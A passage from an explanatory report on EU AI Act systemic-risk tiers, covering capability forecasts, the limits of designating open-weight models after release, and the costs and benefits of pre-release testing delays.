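Signatories of the code also have to estimate, for each systemic risk, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they have to explain their assumptions. Signatories discussed these forecasts in March 2026.

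Suppose a developer's last three models, released six months apart, completed 20, 28 and 36 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the next tier starts at 60 percent. Scores have risen 8 points every six months and the newest model is 24 points short, so the developer would forecast that one of its models will reach the tier in about 18 months. If the developer thought progress might be twice as fast or a third slower, it would give a range of 9 to 27 months.

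Such a forecast does not change any model's tier, but it gives the developer time to build the safeguards it will need. When OpenAI could not rule out its Critical tier for Astra in August 2026, it had to pause some internal work. A good forecast would have made such a pause less likely.

The AI Office can also compare forecasts with what happens later. If a provider keeps reaching tiers earlier than it predicted, it either is bad at forecasting or has a reason to sound reassuring, and in both cases officials should allow a larger margin of error in its other estimates. However, a provider controls its tier definitions, so it can make a forecast come true by moving the threshold. The comparison works only if the AI Office applies the definition the provider was using when it made the forecast.

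### After the weights are public

Moving a model to a higher tier is least effective when the public already has its weights. Suppose Heron's developer releases the weights in November 2026, and the Commission designates the model on 1 February 2027. The developer has the upper-tier duties from that day. The Commission can also restrict market access, as Stan reports, so it could stop the developer from offering the official download.

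Copies of Heron that had already been downloaded could not be recalled. A criminal who downloaded the model in December can keep using it offline without anyone knowing. The duty to protect the weights against theft has also lost most of its purpose, because nobody needs to steal them anymore.

Designation would still require the developer to deal with the risks of any planned upgrade before releasing it. A company that substantially modified Heron after the designation could itself become the provider of an upper-tier model. The developer would also have to look for incidents, and could warn the maintainers of software in which Heron had found flaws. These measures would reduce the harm from existing copies, mainly by helping defenders move faster than attackers.

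Other companies may notice a problem before the Commission does. The EU AI Act Newsletter says that national authorities can ask the Commission to enforce the rules and that companies building on a model can complain about its provider. This is useful when the provider still controls the model, but people can keep downloading an open-weight model between the first complaint and the decision.

### Testing before release and the cost of delay

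One remedy is to settle the tier before release. The Act partly does this by requiring notification before training, but the most useful evidence appears only after training, so Erben and colleagues recommend several notifications. The provider would notify the Commission when it commits its computing resources, send more detail after training, and report again when the model is final. Article 52 requires only the first of these, plus a further notification if the facts change after the Commission has accepted a rebuttal.

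A pause before release shortens the time a company can sell a model. If the company expects to replace the model after a year of sales, a 30-day wait takes about 8 percent of that time and a 90-day wait takes about a quarter. Meanwhile, customers have to use a weaker model, including security teams that want to find flaws before attackers do. A small developer may run short of money during a wait that a larger competitor can afford. Pre-release tests also miss problems that appear only in wide use, so a long wait may reveal little more than a short one.

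Whether a pause is worth its cost depends heavily on what can still be done after release. Suppose that a month's delay costs a company and its customers €50 million, and that there is a 1 percent chance that tests during that month will reveal a danger that would otherwise cause €10 billion of damage. The expected saving is

0.01 × €10 billion = €100 million,

so the delay is worthwhile for an open-weight model, whose release nobody can undo. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it might detect the misuse and cut off access after a tenth of the damage. The pause would then prevent only €1 billion of damage, and the expected saving would fall to €10 million, well below the cost.

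These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The case for settling a model's tier before release, even if that takes a month or two, is strong for an open-weight model. It is weaker for a hosted model that its provider monitors closely and can switch off. The Act's procedure does not distinguish between the two. Developers of open-weight models have the same two weeks to notify as everyone else, and they do not have to wait for the Commission's answer before publishing the weights.
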